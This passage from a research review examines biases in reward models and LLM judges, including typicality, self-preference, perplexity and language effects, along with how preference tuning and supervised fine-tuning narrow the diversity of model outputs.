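with each log-probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. An answer that all ten models find easy to predict gets a style score near zero. A high score means that the answer is unusually predictable for model m in particular.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between style and reward. For each reward model, the average size of this correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12. For some language models it was larger, at 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

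Fein and colleagues call this a bias, but they did not compare equally good answers. Answers that resemble a strong language model's output may deserve higher scores because they are better. The style measure also removes most of the typicality that the ten models agree on, so the low average correlation is not evidence that general typicality has little effect.

Hedging had a much clearer effect in the same study. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated directly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedging does express less confidence, but a reward model should still score a correct answer above a wrong one.

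### What a reward model inherits

If reward models inherit preferences from their base models, two reward models trained on the same comparisons should still differ when their base models differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found this pattern in words that express values. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and about communion, such as "love" and "family". They compared the ten reward models from the earlier study on 54 versions of the "greatest" and "worst" questions. For positive questions, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than the models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

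The researchers found the same difference in the language models underneath. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. To find the words on which the two differed most, they scored each word as

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps the comparison from focusing on words that neither model would say. For instance, a word with a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama scores 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48, while a word that rises from one in a million to five in a million scores almost zero. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came first when they compared small instruction-tuned versions of the two models, and "Love" came last except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons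 between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

These results could still reflect differences in how developers trained the ten reward models, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With the 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. When the researchers varied the amount of data from another collection, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap.

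More data did not always have this effect. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Another research team trained reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between the Llama and Gemma versions. That team's method deliberately preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its original preferences, but nobody has tested this explanation separately.

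The controlled training is strong evidence that a reward model's scores depend partly on its base model, but weaker evidence for a general atypicality penalty. The researchers compared groups of words across two families of models. They did not test whether, when two answers are equally good, each reward model favors the one to which its own base model assigns a higher probability. "Love" and "freedom" are also very common words, so a preference between them is little evidence of how the same models would treat rare ones.

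### How wording affects what a reward model learns

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyze how training on one comparison changes the score of an answer that the reward model has not seen. An ordinary reward model converts the prompt and answer into a vector h, then takes the dot product of h and a set of learned weights. If only those weights change during training, one small training step changes the new answer's score by

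change = c × h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where c is a positive number. The score rises if the new answer's vector is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one.

This suggests one way a base model could affect how a reward model treats unusual wording. Suppose the chosen answer has the vector (2, 1) and the rejected one has (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), and c is 1. A new answer with the vector (2, 1) gains two points, while an equally good answer in unusual words, with the vector (0.5, 2), gains only half a point. The base model's original training largely determines these vectors, so it affects how much an unusual answer's score rises when the reward model learns from ordinary ones.

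Bad answers in unusual wording would also lose fewer points because of the same weak connection. Unusually worded answers, good or bad, might therefore get middling scores, much like the shrinkage that hurts strong candidates with unreliable test scores. This would fit the lower accuracy on dialect text, but it wouldn't explain a lower average score. The account is also simplified, because the vectors usually change during training too.

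Razin and colleagues compare ordinary reward models with implicit ones. A language model trained with DPO can act as an implicit one and score answers itself:

implicit reward = β × ln [probability after training / probability before training]

where β is a positive constant. This formula doesn't give common answers an automatic advantage. If training doubles the probability of both a common answer and a rare one, they get the same reward. But implicit reward models depend heavily on the exact tokens in their training data. Raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from others, which can include different ways of saying the same thing.

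To test this, the researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models on statements that someone might agree or disagree with. They wrote four replies expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the ordinary models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time, because they had learned to prefer particular words.

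The difference was much smaller on more realistic data. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback using six language models, and tested them on three types of examples. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Test examples | Ordinary reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
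| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Ordinary reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on the reworded answers, but rewording reduced their accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. Ordinary reward models therefore rely on wording too. The reworded examples include French and Spanish translations, so part of the drop may come from the models being weaker in those languages.

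These experiments changed both answers in each pair, so they measure whether a reward model can still pick the better answer. They can't show whether it would score a paraphrase below the original. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases for UltraFeedback, and its wording may well be more predictable than the original. A direct test of the penalty would use one reward model to score equally good versions of the same answer, some in common wording and some in rare wording.

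## Language models as judges of predictable and unpredictable text

A language model that judges a text can also compute the text's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to that model. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge's verdicts track perplexity. They first did this to explain self-preference, the tendency of models to favor their own output, which appeared when models compared their own resume summaries with human ones.

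### Self-preference and low perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight early chat models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. They measured self-preference by how much more often a judge agrees with people who chose its answer than with people who rejected it:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | person picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | person picked the other)

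GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%) when they preferred its own answer, but in 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of any judge.

This measure can show a bias where none exists. Suppose GPT-4's answer is actually better in 95% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, which gives a bias of 0.67. The 95% and 10% are invented, but GPT-4 did win 88% of its pairs, so mistaken votes could explain much of the 0.52 bias.

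To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then calculated how often people and judges chose the first answer. Most of the judges favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six they could test did so more strongly than people did. Judges mostly followed perplexity to the same degree whether or not one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges prefer their own text because it is usually familiar to them.

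The test of whether low perplexity explains self-preference leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. One result also fits the explanation poorly. The model oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four judges that followed perplexity more than people did, slightly underrated its own answers even though they had lower perplexity than other models' answers. Noisy human votes also distort the comparison, since they pull the human choices toward 50% and make a more consistent judge look more sensitive to perplexity than people are.

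### Text from the same model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent support for the perplexity explanation. In the study, judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all four families. No judge compared text it had written itself.

Qwen's answers were the strongest, so a Qwen judge that often picks them may be right. The researchers therefore compared how often the same model's answers won under different judges. Yi's answers, the weakest, won 49.7% of comparisons under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the other three, with ties counted as half a win. All four families' answers won more often under their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

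Judges also predicted text from their own model family much better than text from other families, with perplexities of about 2 and 4 respectively. When the researchers added this difference in perplexity to a regression that already controlled for quality and length, the family effect shrank by 61%. For two evenly matched answers, the effect fell from roughly 7 points to 3.

Awuni and colleagues don't claim that low perplexity causes the preference. Perplexity and model family are so closely related here that the judges could be responding to some other feature that models in a family share, such as the way they organize an answer. The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The researchers had to count those pairs as ties, which probably hides some of the family preference.

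### Grading one criterion at a time

If perplexity explains self-preference completely, a judge should treat its own text like anyone else's once the two are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics, where a judge answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. Some of their criteria have a definite answer, such as whether a program passes a particular test. They took the criteria that an output really fails and calculated how often the judge wrongly passes it:

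ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own outputs / average rate for unrelated models' outputs

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed. The ratio of these rates is about 20, and a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. Most judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2.

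For each of the nine judges with open weights, the researchers divided outputs into quarters by their perplexity under that judge. They also asked each judge which outputs it had written. The table gives the combined ratios.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Judge recognized its output | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
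| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

In the most predictable quarter of outputs, self-preference persisted on LiveCodeBench, barely persisted on HealthBench and disappeared on IFEval. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. Because of that shortage, a judge's own outputs probably also cluster at the predictable end of the first quarter, and they may still differ in perplexity from the other outputs there. The first-quarter results should therefore be read with caution.

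Recognition fits the programming results better than perplexity does, but there may be a simpler explanation. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a faulty program, and may then judge it correct because of the same misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models' mistakes are harder for all judges to spot, and found that self-preference mostly remained, but their check can't detect a misunderstanding specific to one model.

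*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) presents different evidence for recognition. Judges scored identical texts differently when the researchers changed only the label saying who wrote them, so familiarity with the text can't explain the difference. In a test without labels, self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity. But that test is a weak test of the perplexity explanation because it removed each model's stylistic cues by design, and style is probably a large part of what makes a model's own text predictable to it.

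### Answers in other languages

Judges might also penalize text in languages that are rare in training data because of its high perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages. They showed each judge a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and told it to ignore the language. They ran every combination twice, once with the correct answer in English and once with it in the other language. If a judge is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its preference for English is 20 percentage points. Each language has the correct answer equally often, so the preference can't come from English answers being better.

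Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always preferred the answer in that language.

The researchers then compared each judge's preference with the difference in log perplexity between the answers. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. They also fitted a regression with a separate term for each language:

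preference = β₀ + β₁ × difference in log perplexity + γ(language)

Perplexity did not fully explain why judges favored English answers over those in other languages. If it had, γ would have been zero for every language. Adding γ improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. At the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus-14B favored an English answer more strongly when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

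The size of this remaining bias is uncertain because the perplexities are noisy. An exam answer can be improbable just because the judge would have phrased it differently, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style before measuring its perplexity. They couldn't check all the rewrites by hand, and they acknowledge that errors in the perplexities would make β₁ too small, so that γ would include part of perplexity's effect.

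Some judges also performed close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili, so they may have avoided answers they couldn't understand. This would still penalize someone who answered correctly in Yoruba, but improving the judges' comprehension would probably help more than correcting for perplexity.

### Human stories and machine stories

Stories don't have right answers as exams do, and unusual writing may be part of the point, so the only available standard is what readers think. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 people and one model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, to rate stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who wrote them. The table gives average ratings for five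 of these qualities.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the AI and human stories about equally on most qualities, and significantly preferred the AI stories only on authenticity and elaboration. The Llama judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, which the instructions defined as avoiding clichés. None of the stories came from a Llama model, so this is a preference for machine-written stories in general, similar to the one many search systems have.

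Perplexity correlated negatively with the judge's ratings on every quality, including surprise, and most strongly for novelty and originality. Part of this could arise because AI stories are more predictable and the judge rated them higher for other reasons. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weakly positive. Among the human stories it was negative, but people also tended to give the less predictable human stories lower ratings, especially for fluency and effectiveness. Some of those stories may have been less well written.

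The human ratings are also an unreliable standard. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings on average, and 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read an Italian version. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, so many raters may have read them in machine translation, while the judge read the original English. If so, the raters and the judge disagreed partly because they read different texts. Tutone and colleagues also used different prompts for the two sets, which adds noise to any comparison between them.

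### Does training give judges a taste for predictable text?

Because all these studies test finished models, they can't show whether a judge's preferences came from its original training on text or from later tuning. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues compared judges before and after tuning. They took the win rate each judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate three other language models gave those answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 25.6 points in the base model and 0.2 points in the tuned version.

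This excess may reflect poor judging more than self-preference. A judge that guesses at random awards itself half of the wins, so if it is also a weak writer, it gets a large excess without favoring its own answers. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had an excess of 41.7 points against the far stronger Llama-3.1-70B, which is about what guessing would produce. Chen and colleagues also found that rewriting both models' answers in one style reduced the excess, for example from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Style therefore seems to matter, although rewriting changes both how predictable an answer is and how easily its writer can recognize it.

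Nik Khah and Bahreini addressed the competence problem and directly tested for a preference for predictable text. They were concerned that tuning might make a model both write more predictably and reward predictable writing. A judge tuned the same way would then not reward a model for learning to write more originally.

They studied OLMo-2 at four stages of training (base, SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning) and Zephyr at three, starting with its base model, Mistral-7B. All the models have about 7 billion parameters. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. After dropping the empty ones, the researchers had 1,389 stories.

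The writing became more predictable in both families. Surprise under the other family's base model fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Zephyr's average surprise fell from 2.11 to 1.58 nats per token after SFT, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9.

### The competence check and the regression

Every stage also judged stories, but only the other family's, so self-preference couldn't affect the results. The researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of asking for a written verdict because base models don't reliably follow instructions.

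A model produces these probabilities even if they don't reflect the content of the texts it is comparing. Before measuring preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore gave each judge 60 pairs, each made up of a story and the same story with its words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. All seven judges passed when asked which story was better.

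Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories, and the researchers fitted this equation:

P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge favors the more predictable of two stories of the same length. For the OLMo-2 base judge, b was −0.057. The average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so this judge was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story than if the two had been equally predictable. If tuning made judges favor predictable text, b should become more negative from one stage to the next.

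| Judge | b, asked which is better | Preferred intact story, asked which is better | Preferred intact story, asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

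By the final stage, OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories had grown by about half a percentage point for an average pair. Zephyr's estimates moved in the opposite direction. The value of b differed significantly from zero only for the OLMo-2 base judge.

With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. To see how large it might be, the researchers repeatedly resampled the ten prompts with replacement and refitted both the base and tuned judges on each sample. The 95% upper bound on growth in the preference was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with a larger difference in surprise than 90% of the others. Intervals based on so few prompts tend to be too narrow, so the true bound may be somewhat higher.

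This bound applies only to the preference for predictable text that tuning added. A judge could already have had such a preference from its original training, as the OLMo-2 base judge apparently did.

The direction of each judge's preference is also uncertain, because every pair compared stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages write more predictably, but they may also write better, since some base-model stories repeated their prompt or stopped mid-sentence. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the equation, b for OLMo-2's final judge went from −0.069 to +0.011. Predictability and training stage are too closely tied in this data to separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for later-stage stories.

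The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody rated the main set of stories for quality. These results are good evidence that tuning doesn't necessarily give a judge a strong preference for predictable text. They can't rule out that preference in larger or newer judges, and Tutone and colleagues' results suggest that Llama-3.3-70B may have it.

### Asking for the more creative story

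The word "creative" caused a much larger problem than predictability did. When asked which story was more creative, both base models passed the scrambled-text check, but all five tuned judges failed. Most of them tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the answer format did not cause the failure.

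Using each model's usual chat format with the SFT judges made little difference. Changing "creative" back to "better" in the question fixed the problem. The original "better" question had a grammatical mistake ("the more better response"), but both SFT judges also passed when it was corrected.

Nik Khah and Bahreini think Zephyr's SFT judge treats unusual text as creative, whether or not it makes sense. This is the opposite of an atypicality penalty, but it would not help a good unconventional writer, whose work could lose to nonsense. The judges did make varied choices between real stories, and some were sensible. One judge preferred a complete story about a silver pitcher to one that broke off at "I wish". But the check gives users little reason to trust a small tuned model's verdicts on creativity.

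In Tutone and colleagues' test, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B gave its highest novelty scores to machine-written stories. It was ten times larger and scored one story at a time, and its instructions defined each quality. A clear definition might also help the smaller judges, but neither study tested this.

Tuning also made the judges in both families more likely to pick the longer story when asked about creativity. It made OLMo-2's judges more sensitive to the order of the stories as well. The average difference between the probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 in the base model to 0.37 in the final one.

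### Three attempts to make good, unpredictable stories

To separate predictability from training stage, the researchers needed pairs of stories by the same model that were equally good but not equally predictable. They tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr's final model, using twelve prompts and allowing enough length for the stories to finish. Before any judge saw the pairs, they used OLMo-2's base model to check that one side was less predictable. For the methods that passed, the two researchers rated four pairs for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was which. Every story on the less predictable side had to score at least 3, and the median score for that side had to be at least 4.

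| Method | Added surprise (nats per token) | Coherence, less predictable side | Coherence, other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.03 | not rated | not rated |
| Raising the temperature | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting from ordinary stories | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

The researchers told the model to write a story to which it would assign a probability below 10%, but the instruction had no measurable effect. The model wrote about apocalypses, last phone calls and hidden rooms. These subjects are dramatic, but language models are trained on a great many stories about them.

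Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 makes improbable tokens more likely at every step, whether or not they suit the story. The change greatly increased surprise but made the writing less coherent. In one story, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, and a character then asks how the river can be missing from the map.

The third method used the natural variation in surprise among ordinary stories for the same prompt. The researchers paired the stories that differed most, but picking the widest gaps exaggerates them, because some are wide by chance. They therefore chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, which lowered the estimate from 0.26 to 0.18 nats per token. Two of the four less predictable stories they rated had serious breaks in logic, including one in which an inherited debt turns into a thriving business.

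This last failure is less conclusive than the others because the researchers deliberately rated the pairs that differed most in predictability. The highest-scoring story in those eight pairs was the less predictable one of its pair, so the model could write a good, relatively unpredictable story, but not reliably. With both methods combined, the two raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might be right, but the researchers did not run any judges on these pairs.

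They suggest trying again with a stronger writer or with human-written stories that people have rated for quality. Tutone and colleagues' collection contains such stories, but each has about two ratings, which is too few to show reliably that any particular pair is equally good.

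## Generators that narrow after preference tuning

Tuned language models often give nearly the same answer each time they get the same request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee says each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. They attribute this repetition to typicality bias in the ratings used for preference tuning. They base this argument on a formula for how a bias in the reward changes what a generator writes.

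### How a reward for typical text sharpens the output

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes the complete answer y to some prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the probability under a reference model, here the base model. RLHF tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the generator's own answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to all answers, and it grows as the generator moves away from the reference. The KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

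Both terms are averages over the generator's answers, so they combine into one sum:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

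The objective is now β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best generator is π*.

Now suppose that the reward includes a bonus for typicality, r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y), where r_true is the answer's real usefulness. Then e^(r/β) equals e^(r_true/β) times π_ref^(α/β), and the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

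The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side must still be rescaled to add up to 1. When α is positive, γ is above 1, which widens the gaps between common and rare answers.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ = 3. If three jokes are equally good, the usefulness factor is the same for all three and cancels.

| Joke | Base model | Probability cubed | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
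| C | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Joke C falls from one answer in five to one in twenty, although nobody thinks it is worse. Its true reward would have to be 0.18 higher (α × ln 2.5) to keep its original odds against joke A. Without typicality bias, γ would be 1 and the three probabilities would not change.

### How large the effect could be

The estimate of α from human ratings, about 0.6, can't be used directly in this formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from each answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

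Suppose two 100-token answers have average log-probabilities per token of −2.0 and −2.1. They differ by 0.1 per token but by 10 in total. With α = 0.57, the ratings imply a bonus of 0.057 for the more typical answer, but the formula would give it 5.7, which is 100 times as large.

If all answers have n tokens, a consistent version is γ = 1 + α/(nβ). With 100 tokens and β = 0.1, γ is only 1.06. This would multiply the odds of the more typical answer over the other by about 1.8, a noticeable change but far from a collapse. With β = 0.001, γ would be 6.7. The effect of typicality bias therefore depends heavily on the KL weight and the length of the answers.

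This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the annotators' bias exactly and that training reaches the optimum. It also treats all of α as bias, although some of it may reflect clearer writing. Developers usually use the SFT model as the reference, so the typicality bonus multiplies probabilities that SFT has already changed. The derivation shows that typicality bias can narrow a generator's output, but we need other evidence to know how much of the narrowing it causes.

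### Collapse without typicality bias

The same formula predicts collapse even if annotators have no preference for typical text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers, a and b, at the optimum. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The odds of one output over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a β of 0.001, GX-Chen and colleagues' example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If joke C scored 0.01 higher than joke A, the tuned model would tell it roughly 8,800 times as often as joke A. The generator would collapse onto the least typical of the three jokes, perhaps because of a meaningless quirk in the reward model.

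If two answers have exactly the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. Equal rewards are common when the reward only records whether an answer is correct. Reducing β therefore doesn't make the rarer of two correct answers more likely relative to the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is true, but a joke that appears once in 8,800 answers is effectively gone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

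Mode collapse differs from an atypicality penalty. A collapsed generator favors one answer and rarely produces others, even common ones. Typicality bias is one reason the favored answer might be a common one.

### Narrowing during supervised fine-tuning

Much of the narrowing happens before preference tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family, at different stages of training. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how much poems written for the same prompt differ in meaning. It was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. SFT, which uses no preference comparisons, removed more than half of the original diversity, and DPO then removed about half of what was left.

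Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined this with Olmo 3, whose developers released models from every stage of three lines of training. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

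| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their diversity at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already narrowed. But Instruct then regained some diversity, which makes the data a more convincing explanation.

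DPO's larger effect on Instruct fits the typicality account, but the evidence is weak. DPO may have removed little diversity from Think only because little was left. A GPT model also judged some of Instruct's comparisons, so those don't directly reflect human taste.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning needn't narrow a model much. But the RL-Zero models weren't rewarded for creative writing, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of such comparisons, but their 16 stories per prompt contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared stories in pairs, so a model could win on polish even if its stories for a prompt were nearly the same.

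Some of the lost diversity was only variety among wrong answers. A base model that gets a problem wrong in five different ways looks diverse, and training that removes the errors will lower its diversity score. To separate this effect from the loss of varied correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. They found that 83% of the drop remained on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but only 38% on a set of short Python problems.

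The narrowing was also more in meaning than in vocabulary. From the base model to the final Think model, a measure of varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct words would make the stories seem more diverse after training.

### Favorites that aren't typical

Some of the choices that tuned models favor are rare in human writing. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied names such as Elara and Elias, which recur in stories from many models. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," three of the answers they print open with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

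The sharpening formula can't produce this on its own. Raising probabilities to a power widens the gaps between equally good answers but never changes their order. If the base model gave Elara a lower probability than Anna, a typicality bonus would make Elara rarer still. Either the base model already favored Elara in this kind of story, or something else in training raised the name's probability.

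The repetition may come from the training examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced a recurring combination of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Similarly, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, which is hardly the city people mention most. These cases are bad for variety, but they are poor evidence that the models prefer what is common in human text.

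### Chat templates

The format of the prompt also affects diversity. Chat models normally receive a user's message inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. The models gave more diverse answers without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story prompts, removing the template raised diversity by 18% to 37%, depending on the model.

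In one test, Yun and colleagues asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science when the template was used, but also covered subjects such as sports, health and politics when it was removed. Replacing the template's special markers with the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the diversity.

The template probably works as a cue. During tuning, the model learns to write in a certain way after the template's markers, so the markers later bring that behavior back. If so, the template controls how strongly the narrowing appears but didn't create it. The effect doesn't require preference tuning, since one of the five models had gone through SFT only and still wrote more varied stories without the template.

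Removing the template has drawbacks. Yun and colleagues found that using the same format in training and in use is important for solving mathematics problems and following detailed instructions. Their diversity measures don't cover the quality of the more varied stories.

Karouzos and colleagues also changed the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points on some tasks, but diversity did not recover. They conclude that the narrowing is in the models' weights and that changes at inference time alone can't fix it. The template results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, because both conditions used the same weights and differed only in the prompt.

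### Models that are too diverse

A model can also vary more than the people it imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, measures variation with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For a fixed list of answers, it is the sum of their squared probabilities. In the joke example, it is 0.38 for the base model and 0.64 after tuning. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the target's, which is 1.7 here if the base model is the target. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning the model is too diverse.

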